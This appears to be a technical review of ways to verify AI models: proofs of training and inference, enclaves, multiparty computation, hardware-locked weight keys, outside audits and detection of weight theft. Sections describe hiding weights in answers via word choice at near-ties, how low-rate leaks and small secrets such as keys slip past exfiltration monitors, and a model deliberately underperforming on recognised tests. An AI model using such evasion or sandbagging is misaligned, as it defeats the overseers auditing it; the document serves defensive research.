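*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model performs, despite the "proof of training" in its name. The trainer commits to a checkpoint before the auditor chooses some test text, then proves the model's loss on that text without revealing the weights. Because the trainer didn't know the text in advance, it couldn't train the model to do well on it.

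The benchmarks cover the main operations of a forward pass: matrix products, attention, activation functions, normalization and softmax. The proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long training lasted, but it also can't show how the model was trained. For example, if the test input is (4, 2) and the correct output is 22, the weights (3, 5) and (7, −3) both give zero loss, because 4·3 + 2·5 = 22 and 4·7 − 2·3 = 22, so both models would pass regardless of their training data.

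The proof can still support some claims about training. For example, a trainer could prove that a fine-tuned model has a lower loss on medical text than the original. In earlier research that Liang and colleagues cite, such fine-tuning lowered the loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, a difference far too large to result from rounding.

The estimated proving time for a 512-token text on one A100 rose from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, across 14 models. Softmax took more than half the time on the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, and checking a proof took less than half a second. The proving times are sums of separate benchmarks on artificial data, and some parts are interpolated, so a complete proof may take longer.

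Nobody has tried anything like this on a frontier training run, but a rough extrapolation from the figures suggests that committing to one checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take 34 to 39 hours on one GPU. At that rate, committing to a checkpoint after each of a million steps would take about 4,200 GPU-years.

A training run on 15 trillion tokens covers about 29 billion texts of 512 tokens. The table gives an extrapolated time for proving a forward pass on every text.

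| Model | Assumption | Extrapolated time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 130.6 seconds per text | About 121,000 years |
| 1 trillion parameters | Proving time keeps rising as slowly as in the tests | About 880,000 years |
| 1 trillion parameters | Proving time rises in proportion to size | About 9.3 million years |

Even 100,000 GPUs would need nearly nine years in the middle case. The figures are also too low for a proof of training, because the backward pass usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and the optimizer adds more.

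Faster proof systems would take much less time, though. At the speed FlashProve reached on Llama 4 Maverick, proving 15 trillion tokens would take about 4,300 GPU-years, or five months on 10,000 GPUs. This is another extrapolation that covers only forward passes, and FlashProve's default proof checks just one output token per text. FlashProve also computes commitments faster, taking 39 minutes for 400 billion parameters, which scales to a little over an hour and a half for a trillion.

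A larger obstacle may be that these proofs need integer arithmetic, while developers train in floating point. Xia and colleagues consider it an open question whether integer formats are accurate enough for training. They suggest committing to the run as it happens and later proving only a random sample of steps. Proving one step in a thousand would reduce the computation needed for proofs a thousandfold, but would usually miss a single false step.

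### What attested training can show

Attested training avoids most of this overhead. The confidential mode that Asad and Grunseid measured lengthened 16-bit training on one server by only 10 to 13%. What attested training can prove depends on what the training program puts in its signed record.

| Claim | What the record must contain | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A hash of the training program and its settings | Whether the program does what its authors intended |
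| Data | A hash of every batch the program read | Whether the files contain what their labels say |
| Computation used | A count of the operations that led to the weights | Any work done outside the record |

Counting the operations is hard when thousands of chips share a training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor for each chip that attaches a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. Suppose one chip uses 10 units of computation to produce a result and sends it to two others, which perform 5 more units each before a fourth chip combines their results. The receipts from those two chips each show 15 units. Adding them gives 30, but the real total is 20 because the first chip's work is counted twice, so the receipts have to record where each part of the work came from. The receipts could also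 include hashes of the data, which a developer could later show to an auditor.

These receipts are only a proposal. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a workshop that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, says current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for training the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Attested training is therefore practical today for fine-tuning and for smaller models that fit on one server.

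### Joint training on private data

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is worth considering when several organizations, such as hospitals with patient records, want to train one model but can't show each other their data. Sharing only the gradients would not keep the records private. In the small model, the weights changed by (2, 1), from (1, 4) to (3, 5), which reveals that the first input was twice the second. Under MPC, the data, gradients and intermediate weights all stay in secret shares.

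So far, training under secure multiparty computation (MPC) has worked only for fairly small models. In 2022 the GPU system Piranha trained a VGG image classifier under MPC in a little over a day. Drynx and zkMLaaS combine MPC with interactive proofs that the parties computed their updates correctly, but Liao and colleagues describe both as limited to simple models.

At the rate FuseFSS reached for inference on LLaMA-7B, the forward passes alone for training on a small dataset of a million tokens would take about 39 hours and 2.1 petabytes of keys. That estimate assumes public weights, but in joint training the weights must also stay secret, at least until the end, because their changes reveal the data.

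If several hospitals want to train a model on their pooled records and all trust the same chips, an enclave takes much less computation than secure multiparty computation (MPC). MPC makes more sense when the hospitals don't all trust the same chips and the model is small. MPC protects the records only during training, so the finished model may still reveal some of what it memorized. MPC also doesn't check whether the hospitals' data is genuine.

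### Proving that something did not happen

A developer may want to prove that it didn't train on a particular book. Akgül and colleagues note that tests on the finished model can't reliably confirm or rule out that the model saw a specific record.

A complete chain of checkpoints is better for proving that a file wasn't used, because it commits the developer to all the data the model was trained on. If the developer sorts the hashes of all the files before committing to the list, it can prove that a file isn't in the list by revealing the two adjacent hashes that the file's hash would fall between. For example, if 40 and 77 are next to each other in the list, no file in it has the hash 50.

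This works only if every step is correct and the chain starts from random weights. Otherwise, a developer could train on the book in secret, call the result W_0 and start an honest chain from there. A slightly edited copy or a paraphrase of the book would also have a different hash. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests simply showing that all the data came from known, audited datasets. The auditors then have to look for copies and paraphrases.

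Proving that no other training run took place is even harder, and the verifier has to account for the chips instead of the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes adding up a data centre's declared and verified work and comparing the total with what its chips could have done. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, no such run took place on those chips.

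The sums are not exact, however. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run that an operator declares as 10²⁵ operations may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who accepted repeated operations as the explanation for the difference, without checking, could miss 5 × 10²⁴ operations of secret work. Shavit's snapshots would help, because a developer would have to explain any weights that an inspector found on a chip. But neither method covers chips that the inspector doesn't know about, so Shavit also proposed tracking chips through the supply chain.

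## Keeping model weights secret

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its owner's involvement. The people who might copy them include users, auditors, the data centre's staff, the developer's own employees and outside thieves. The table shows which of these people each method prevents from seeing the weights.

| Method | User | Auditor | Data-centre operator | Insider at the developer | Outside thief |
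|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Enclave | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it breaks the hardware | Only if the insider can't reach the original file or release keys | Yes, unless the software inside has a flaw |
| MPC with the weights in shares | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the computing parties collude | Only if the developer keeps no complete copy | Yes, unless the thief robs enough of the parties |

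A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights only from the people who check it. The prover needs an unencrypted copy, which an operator or thief who controls the prover's server can steal. A developer that generates its proofs on separate machines has one more copy to guard.

An enclave protects the copy of the weights on the server. The chip encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for the computation, according to *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide from the US research organization RAND. This should protect the data even if an attacker controls the operating system, though the physical attacks on Intel and AMD chips undermine it. An auditor can check an enclave without seeing the weights by reading its source code and comparing measurements.

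Model weights are hardest to keep secret from the developer's employees, because the complete weights file normally exists on the developer's machines when training ends. Enclaves and MPC protect the copies that serve users, so an insider who can reach the original doesn't have to defeat either.

### Releasing keys to approved hardware

Releasing the decryption key only after a successful attestation is especially useful when a customer insists on running the model on its own machines, as a government might to keep the model within its borders. Without a technical check, the developer can rely only on a contract to stop the customer from copying the weights.

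*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026. The manifest sets out a common procedure for releasing keys. The developer encrypts the weights and approves the conditions for unlocking them. A key broker, the server that controls the decryption key, enforces those conditions.

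The steps are much the same as in the earlier example request, except that the broker, rather than the developer's server, checks the evidence. The broker requires signed evidence from the GPU only if the conditions call for it, and it also checks that nobody has revoked the certificates. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

The developer can also withdraw access if the conditions change. This can stop the broker from releasing the key again, but it can't retrieve weights that someone has already copied out of the enclave.

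OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate Intel and AMD confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration is much less informative because it runs the broker and the customer's software in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests in the public test suite also use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Pogorelec points out that passing them shows that the code follows the protocol's logic, but a developer has to test the real hardware separately.

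Even if the chip is genuine, the broker can't distinguish its signature from one made by an attacker who has extracted its key. The attacker could sign false evidence on an ordinary computer and receive the decryption key there, so one stolen chip key could expose the whole model. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping a list of approved chips, so that a key from any other chip would be useless.

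Insiders could also attack the broker. An employee who can change the conditions for releasing the key could approve a program that writes the decrypted weights to a disk. The program's attestation would be genuine and would meet the new conditions, so the broker would release the key.

### Splitting the weights between custodians

A developer can avoid relying on one organization by splitting the weights into secret shares and giving each custodian one share. In the earlier example, one company holds 200 and another holds 59. Neither company can work out from its own number that the weight is 3, so a thief would have to steal both numbers.

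Suppose each company independently has a 5% chance of a break-in over a year. The chance that thieves get both shares is 0.25%. If each company held a complete copy instead, one break-in would be enough, and the chance of theft would be 9.75%. An MPC system that splits only the prompts, as FuseFSS does by default, can therefore make the weights easier to steal than on a single server.

The usual privacy labels for these systems don't show whether the custodians can see the weights. Das and colleagues distinguish input privacy, which hides the user's prompt from the server, from model privacy, which hides the server's weights from the user. Mutual privacy combines the two and has the highest overhead. But a protocol between a user and a developer's server can provide mutual privacy even when the server holds the complete weights. A developer who wants to protect against theft from the server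 has to check that the weights themselves enter the computation as shares.

Even then, the custodians may learn something about the model. Das and colleagues note that encrypted systems can still reveal the number of tokens and the amount of communication. The amount of communication depends partly on the size of the model's layers, so it could give away some of the design without revealing any weights.

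MPC is far too slow to serve the largest models, but splitting a stored file into shares requires very little computation. A developer could store the shares of its backup weights in different places and combine them only when it needs the weights. It could also split just the decryption key. Two custodians would each run a key broker, check the enclave's attestation independently and send the enclave one share of the key, so an employee of one custodian could not release the key alone. The enclave would still hold the complete weights while the model runs, and splitting the key does not protect them there.

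### How repeated proofs can reveal the weights

Publishing one of Sable's proofs can be safe, but publishing thousands is unsafe because each proof opens some entries in the encoded list of weights.

In the small example, the prover encodes the weights (3, 5) as the list 3, 5, 7, 9, whose entries lie on a line. If one proof opens the 7 and another opens the 9, anyone who has both proofs can extend the line backwards to recover both weights. Verifiers rely on this redundancy to catch a cheating prover, but they can also use it to reconstruct entries that the prover never opened.

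Solberg calculates how long this would take for a real model. A column of 2²³ weights, about 8.4 million, becomes a list of 2²⁴ entries, and any half of the entries determine the rest. Each proof opens 153 random groups of four entries. After T proofs, the expected share of the list that a verifier has seen is

1 − e^(−153T/2²²)

which reaches one half after about 19,000 proofs. Every column of weights leaks at the same time, so the verifier can then solve for the whole model. At Sable's 6.4 cents for each 4,096-token proof, the GPU time for all these proofs would come to about $1,200. Several customers could also pool the proofs they had received.

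A hiding commitment prevents this by adding a random mask, such as the multiple of X(X − 1) used earlier. In one example, the prover adds 20·X(X − 1) to the line 3 + 2X and leaves out the entries at 0 and 1, which are the weights. The entries at 2, 3 and 4 are then 47, 28 and 49 modulo 101. A verifier that sees only the 47 learns nothing about the weights, because for any pair of weights some mask gives 47. If it also sees the 28, it can calculate 28 − 3·47, which is −12 modulo 101 and equals the first weight minus three times the second. With all three entries, it can calculate both weights.

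A larger mask can cover more openings, but a mask of fixed size eventually runs out if the proofs keep opening new entries. Solberg puts the limit for FlashProve's hiding commitment at 688,127 batches, or roughly 16 million requests. One GPU proving full batches nonstop would take nearly five years to reach it, but 1,000 GPUs would take less than two days.

The developer can then make a new commitment with a new mask, which takes another 39 minutes. The new commitment is a different string, so users need evidence that it contains the same weights. An auditor could confirm this in a signed statement, or the developer could prove it. If the developer exceeded the limit instead, the proofs could still be sound, but they would no longer be guaranteed to hide the weights.

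The limit comes from FlashProve's design, not from zero-knowledge proofs in general. Song proposes a commitment for FlashProve-Next that supports any number of proofs. The prover opens the encoded entries inside the proof and shows that they are correct, so the verifier never sees them. This design is less complete than FlashProve's. Song has not yet proved that the newest version of the prover hides everything it should, and a test on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model used public weights. The proofs may also reveal a model's rough dimensions, because Song leaves hiding differences between architectures to later work.

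### Detecting weights hidden in answers

A thief who controls an inference server still has to get the weights out of the data centre. If the network allows only answers to leave, the thief can hide the weights in the answers, a technique called steganography. For example, where "big" and "large" fit equally well in a sentence, the server could write "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. The answer would look ordinary to other readers, but an accomplice posing as a customer could decode the message.

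*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, proposes a way to detect whether a server is leaking model weights through the model's answers. A gateway between the server and the outside world logs every prompt, answer and random seed. A separate, trusted server then recomputes a random sample of the answers to check them. The seed determines which token the server should choose, so "large" where the seed gives "big" is a sign of tampering.

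Rounding makes the check less certain. In the experiments, it could change the choice at about 2% of tokens, where two candidates had nearly equal scores. A careful thief could hide data only at those near-ties. If the verifier would accept n different tokens at some position, the choice between them can carry at most

log₂ n

bits. One acceptable token carries no information, and two carry one bit. Without any check, the server could pick any of the roughly 152,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, which gives about 17 bits per token. With two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, the average is only 0.02 bits.

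For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their method reduces the data a thief can send undetected to less than 0.5% of what would otherwise be possible. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends out a terabyte of text per day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then, the developer may have found the intruder or replaced the model.

This result requires the gateway to be the only way for data to leave, because a thief who can send data through the timing of messages, or carry away a disk, doesn't need to alter the answers. The developer must also be able to trust the verification server and the logs, and the thief must not be able to predict which answers the server will check. The method doesn't cover a model that reveals its own weights as intended behavior, because a trusted copy would give the same answer.

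False alarms could make the method hard to use. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, but the main text gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to each token, then at 0.01% about 3% of honest 300-token answers would contain at least one false alarm, and at 1% about 95% would.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reduces this problem by combining evidence from many answers. Its monitor keeps scores that start at 1 and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. A suspicious mismatch raises a score and an answer without one lowers it, by amounts that depend on earlier answers. An honest server's average is not expected to grow, so it has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Allowing for errors in calibration, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee applies only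 while the prompts and the serving software remain similar to those used for calibration.

In tests on four models, the monitor always caught a thief who didn't know the random seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier method, set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It missed this thief and raised false alarms on nearly every series of honest answers. The comparison is a little harsh on the earlier method, because the earlier paper leaves open how to combine the results for separate tokens.

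A thief who knows the seed can choose near-ties more carefully. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor failed to detect a leak of 0.03 bits per token within 250 answers. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400, or roughly 30 answers of the length used in the tests. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets can still escape. One such secret could be the key to the encrypted weights, which is all a thief needs after copying the encrypted file.

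An exact check would leave no near-ties to exploit. If the server runs an integer model and can't choose the seed, only one token is correct at each position. Anthropic lists internal security among the possible uses of its proofs, and a gateway could block any answer that lacks a valid one. The proof would have to cover every token, which FlashProve's doesn't by default. The gateway should also keep the proofs inside the data centre, because a compromised prover could hide data in the random numbers that a zero-knowledge proof contains. An 18.78-megabyte proof could hold far more hidden data than a page of text.

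### Imitating the model

None of these methods stops a customer from sending a model many prompts, collecting the replies and training another model to imitate them. The imitation won't have the same weights, but it may be good enough to compete with the original. Proofs could help the imitator a little, because they confirm that the answers came from the advertised model and not a cheaper substitute. To make imitation harder, the developer has to limit what customers can ask or watch for suspicious patterns in their requests.

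## Audits by outside parties

An outside auditor tests a model and publishes a result for other people to rely on. If the model is closed, the developer won't share the weights, and the auditor won't share the test questions because the developer could train on them.

In most audits today, the auditor sends test questions through the developer's ordinary service, so they arrive on the developer's servers in readable form. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that contracts may not prevent accidental leaks into later training data. They cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. They know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its benchmark secret.

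One solution is to give both the weights and the questions to a third party. *TRUCE* (2024) describes this option, which works only if both sides trust the same organization, and proposes an enclave as an alternative.

### One audit, three methods

Suppose a developer has published a commitment to a model's weights, and an auditor has 1,000 secret multiple-choice questions. The auditor publishes a hiding commitment to the questions and correct answers, so neither side can later change what it committed to. The model answers each question with a single letter and gets 870 right, and the auditor publishes a score of 87%.

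| Method | What the developer learns | What the auditor learns | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The score | The score | The chip makers, the program and whoever has custody of the server |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The questions and the score | The score, and the answers if the developer proves them separately | The cryptography and the verifier's code |
| MPC between the two sides | The score | The score | Each other to follow the protocol, unless it has malicious security |

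With an enclave, the two sides agree on a program that checks the weights and questions against their commitments, runs the test and releases only the score. Each side checks the attestation, then encrypts its weights or questions for the enclave. The enclave signs a record that links the score to both commitments, then shuts down. If the model fits on one server, confidential mode should add only a few per cent to the cost of an ordinary test.

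Releasing only the score also limits how much of the weights malicious code could leak by hiding them in the output. A whole number from 0 to 1,000 can carry only about 10 bits, a tiny fraction of the weights, while a thousand long answers could carry far more.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer has to see the questions. This doesn't spoil the first audit, since the developer committed to the weights before the auditor revealed the questions. But the developer could train its next model on those questions, so the auditor would need 1,000 new ones for each later audit.

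FlashProve suits a multiple-choice test because its default proof covers one token. At its published speed, proving 1,000 answers from a 400-billion-parameter model would take about 2.6 hours on one H100, if each question fits in 1,024 tokens. The proofs would take up 18.8 gigabytes. If the answers were 300 tokens long and every token needed its own proof, the audit would take about 32 days of GPU time.

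To keep the questions secret, the developer could make the proofs inside an enclave that the auditor has checked. If somebody broke the enclave, the questions could leak, but the score would still be reliable.

With MPC, the developer contributes the weights as secret shares and the auditor contributes the questions. Most protocols assume that both sides follow the rules, but a developer that wants a good score has a reason to break them. The auditor also needs a way to check that the shares match the committed weights.

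The computation is still far too slow. Generating 1,000 one-token answers one after another from a 405-billion-parameter model would take about a year and a half at the rate Das and colleagues project for the two-party system BumbleBee. SIGMA would take about four and a half days, but it needs two servers and a dealer that don't collude, and 4.9 petabytes of keys.

### Enclave audits in practice

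In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built the enclave version and extended it to the model's users. One enclave runs the audit and publishes the signed result in a public log. Another serves users, and it loads a model only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with signed evidence of the model's audit score.

One paper tested Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon enclaves on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclaves had no GPU and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in an enclave, 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's own figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with a GPU and leaves out the enclave, which roughly doubled the cost again. A GPU with a confidential mode should remove most of this overhead.

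Limited memory also forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress the model to 4 bits. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while the 16-bit version scored 58.9%, though the two runs also had different context sizes. An enclave can sign a statement that the compressed model came from the original, and Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer serve the original on that basis. A regulator should be wary of this, because the statement doesn't show that the two models score the same.

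The non-profit OpenMined has done the most to bring enclave audits into use. Its software, PySyft, runs code in an enclave only after both sides have approved the code. Each side can first share a mock version of its secret, with the same format but invented contents, so the other side can write code for it.

In 2024, OpenMined ran a trial of a secure enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using a public model and public data in place of secret ones. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they tested GPT-2, an old model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds to move the data and run the test. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the enclave produced certificates proving that it ran only the evaluation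 code that Anthropic and the institute had both approved.

In 2026 OpenMined repeated the exercise with weights and prompts that were actually secret, using Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The auditing institute AVERI tested the model on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran an audit with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers themselves, so they saw the individual answers and not just a score.

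Each side may also have secret code, which makes it hard for the other to approve the program. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code while a tool checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions, such as adding two arrays, and nothing that sends data out. Google's serving software contained too many proprietary parts for this, so some of the code ran without inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted.

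A more serious weakness is that Google developed the model, owned the cloud and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against the user. But in this audit, the cloud provider was also the company that was not supposed to see the questions, and it had physical custody of the server, which the known hardware attacks require. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement requires more trust in Google. Running the audit in another company's cloud, with a verifier the auditor controls, would give much stronger evidence.

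The trial did show that a large developer's lawyers and security staff can agree to such an audit. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing overhead. They put that overhead at less than 5%, a figure from NVIDIA rather than the trial. In March 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to do research with OpenMined on confidential evaluations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says this research will inform voluntary standards.

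### Audits by proof

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how to prove test results for many kinds of models, from simple regressions to small language models. The paper's language model had only 250,000 parameters, yet each token took 2,781 seconds to prove. At that rate, the 1,000-question audit would have taken 32 days, compared with FlashProve's estimated 2.6 hours for a model 1.6 million times as large.

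The developer can publish a proof for every answer or a single proof of the score. With separate proofs, anyone can recalculate the score and look for other problems, such as worse results for one group of people, but a competitor could train a model on the answers. A single proof hides the answers, so outsiders can't make those extra checks.

South and colleagues used public test questions, but they suggest that a developer could publish a hash of a private test and prove that its new model does better on that test than its old one. Outsiders would learn little from this proof unless somebody they trusted had vouched for the questions.

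Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, compared zero-knowledge proofs with enclaves and MPC. In their tests, proving one result from a logistic regression took about 0.6 seconds, over 100,000 times as long as running the model. Their figures for enclaves (1.05 to 2.13 times the ordinary running time) and MPC (30 seconds for an image classifier on one system) come from earlier papers that used other models and hardware, so the comparison is of little use for estimating relative running times for a language model.

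One recommendation is to use zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, in which an auditor checks one result, perhaps months later, without trusting a chip or taking part in the computation. For a busy service, a hardware enclave or proofs for a random sample of results are more practical.

Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for bank supervision in *ZK-SR117*. US examiners have to check the models that banks use for lending, and banks often hand over documents, customer data and sometimes weights for this. The researchers instead proved a measure of fairness between white and nonwhite applicants for a logistic regression with just four inputs, using 32,768 real mortgage applications. They split the applications into 32 batches, each of which took less than four seconds to prove.

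They prefer proofs because an examiner who relies on an enclave must trust the chip maker as well as the bank, and researchers have broken Intel's older enclaves several times. They concede that enclaves are faster and easier to deploy, and call the choice a policy decision. Their argument is convincing for a small model, since a few seconds of proving is acceptable and the bank, which already owns the loan records, learns nothing new by making the proof. It's weaker for the 1,000-question audit because the developer would see the auditor's secrets.

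A bank could still cheat by choosing favourable records. In Uddin and colleagues' design, the examiner issues a random number that determines which records the bank must use. The bank has to commit to its full set of records first so that it can't remove unfavourable ones before the draw. The supervisor has to announce the date of the draw in advance so that a corrupt supervisor can't wait for a number that favours the bank. The experiments used a fixed number and did not test these protections.

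A valid proof can also certify a meaningless statistic. During the project, a placeholder code in the mortgage data distorted the fairness measure. The team noticed because the code also made proof generation fail, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed. Proofs also do not reduce sampling error. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, a correctly computed score of 87% still has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

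### Checking that users get the audited model

A company could pass an audit with one model and serve another. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. They cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars' software behaved differently during emissions tests than on the road.

The provider can supply evidence that its answers come from the committed weights the auditor tested. South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer immediately and produce a proof only if somebody challenges the answer. As with other spot checks, the challenges have to be random and frequent. The two sides also have to agree on who pays for each proof, which could be whoever loses the challenge.

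An enclave can check a model's weights with much less computation. Tinfoil (2026), a confidential-computing company, describes Modelwrap, a tool that computes and publishes a Merkle root of the weights. The enclave reads the weights from a protected disk that detects any change from the published version.

Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought that proving which model version is running was both feasible and commercially useful. Developers themselves have reason to want such proof, because it could reveal tampering by an insider.

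Updates make it harder to link an audit to the model in use. Even a harmless change to the weights changes the cryptographic commitment. Regulators would have to decide which updates need a full audit and which need only a shorter test, or else providers might put off useful repairs.

Even with the same weights, hidden instructions, filters and outside tools can make the service behave differently from the model in the audit, so the audit record should specify them too. Schnabl and colleagues also mention the risk that the model might recognize a test and deliberately underperform, for example to hide a dangerous ability. A commitment to the weights can't remove this risk, because the same weights produce the model's behavior both in tests and in normal use.

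### Protections only the provider can install

Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers can't adopt cryptographic or hardware protections alone. This finding covers ten of the defences: eight private-inference protocols, confidential GPUs and zkLLM.

Customers can use six other defences against the provider. Five disguise or hold back sensitive parts of the prompt. The sixth is a statistical test that compares the provider's answers with answers from the original weights. In mid-2024 it found differences at 11 of 31 endpoints serving Llama models. Customers of a closed model don't have the original weights, so they can use the test only to see whether the service has changed.

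Zhou and colleagues examined seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU's AI Act, and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model processed their requests or how many tokens those requests used.

A regulator that wants customers to have evidence that answers come from the audited weights would have to require providers to supply it. The rule could let each provider choose between an enclave and zero-knowledge proofs. The rule should also specify who may verify an attestation, because a customer who distrusts the provider has little reason to trust a check run by the provider's own service.

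Large customers can ask for the same things in a contract. The contract could specify the commitment to the audited model, require notice of updates, and give the customer the right to demand proofs of randomly chosen answers. It also needs a penalty for failing to produce a proof, or a provider that has cheated could refuse to provide one. A customer who buys through a reseller needs the reseller to obtain the same promises from the company that runs the model. Individual users can't negotiate these terms, so they depend more on regulation.

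### Inspecting the model and questioning staff

Trask and colleagues note that many evaluators need direct access to a model's weights for certain tests, such as reading the activations inside the model or changing them to see how its behavior shifts. An enclave could run such a test if the evaluator and the developer both approved the code. But researchers often choose the next experiment after seeing the last result, and waiting for approval each time would slow them down. Activations also reveal much more about the weights than a score does, so a developer might refuse to let them leave the enclave.

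Other questions an auditor may have are about people, such as whether managers ignored a warning or why the developer abandoned a safety test. Uddin and colleagues point out that a signature can prove that a separate reviewer signed a report, but not that the reviewer examined the model properly. They think careless approval by supposedly independent reviewers may be the main way that oversight of banks' models fails. To detect careless approval, an auditor has to interview staff and read internal records, and may need legal powers to do so.

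## Verification at frontier scale and between rivals

Suppose a provider runs a model like Llama 4 Maverick and processes a trillion tokens a day, counting both input and output. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second per H100, proving them all would keep about 105,000 H100s running continuously. Serving the same tokens would take only about 1,460 H100s, because proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as serving.

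| Method | Share of traffic covered | Extra H100s | Increase in GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | All | 15 to 45 | 1 to 3% |
| FlashProve | 0.1% | About 105 | About 7% |
| FlashProve | 1% | About 1,050 | About 72% |
| FlashProve | All | About 105,000 | About 7,200% |

The enclave row uses the losses Asad and Grunseid measured on a well-configured B200 server. FlashProve's percentages are probably too high for many real services, because the serving baseline covers only reading input, and writing output takes much more GPU time per token. If the provider needed five times as many GPUs to serve its traffic, proving 0.1% of that traffic would add about 1.4% to the GPUs it needs.

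Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is far too slow for this scale. Das and colleagues project that generating one token with a 70-billion-parameter model would take minutes to hours. If the model generated a tenth of the trillion tokens, even SIGMA, the fastest system in their projections, would need about 133 million pairs of servers.

### How far a sample of proofs goes

A verifier can catch frequent cheating with proofs of far less than 0.1% of traffic. One H100 can make about 9,300 FlashProve proofs a day. If each proof checks a randomly chosen token and all of them pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than about one token in 3,100 is false. One GPU would give the same confidence for a provider ten times as large.

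The provider would have to serve FlashProve's integer model, though. An honest provider that served the 16-bit version would fail more than 600 of the 9,300 checks.

FlashProve also accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request. A provider could use the advertised model for the first 1,024 tokens of every conversation and a cheaper one after that, and no proof would expose the switch.

FlashProve's default proof checks only one output token per window, so covering whole replies is a stricter task. Proving each of the model's 100 billion output tokens separately would take nearly 11 million H100s. Sable proves whole replies together. At the speed Solberg measured for batches of four texts, proving a trillion tokens would take about 179,000 RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, but that figure is for a much smaller model, and the proofs don't hide its weights.

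*Maverick* describes a way to avoid this work by having the user's device check the server's matrix products against data the device has stored in advance. The server then only has to run ordinary inference. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes, the device needs to store only 3.3 gigabytes. But the device has to take part in the whole computation, so the method suits a customer using the model live better than a regulator checking past answers.

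### What nobody has measured at this scale

The largest models run on several servers at once, a setup that Asad and Grunseid didn't test in confidential mode. For a model with two trillion parameters, FlashProve might need about 1.5 terabytes of main memory instead of 290 gigabytes, but this estimate is extrapolated from a single model.

Attention makes long texts harder for the provers. A text 100 times as long as FlashProve's 1,024 tokens has about 10,000 times as many attention scores, so a speed of 110 tokens per second is a poor guide to the speed on a 100,000-token document. The start-up Attestable reports proving 53 tokens per second on one H100, for a 31-billion-parameter model and a single text of about 16,000 tokens. But noze notes that, as of 12 August, Attestable had published nothing that would let an outsider rerun the test.

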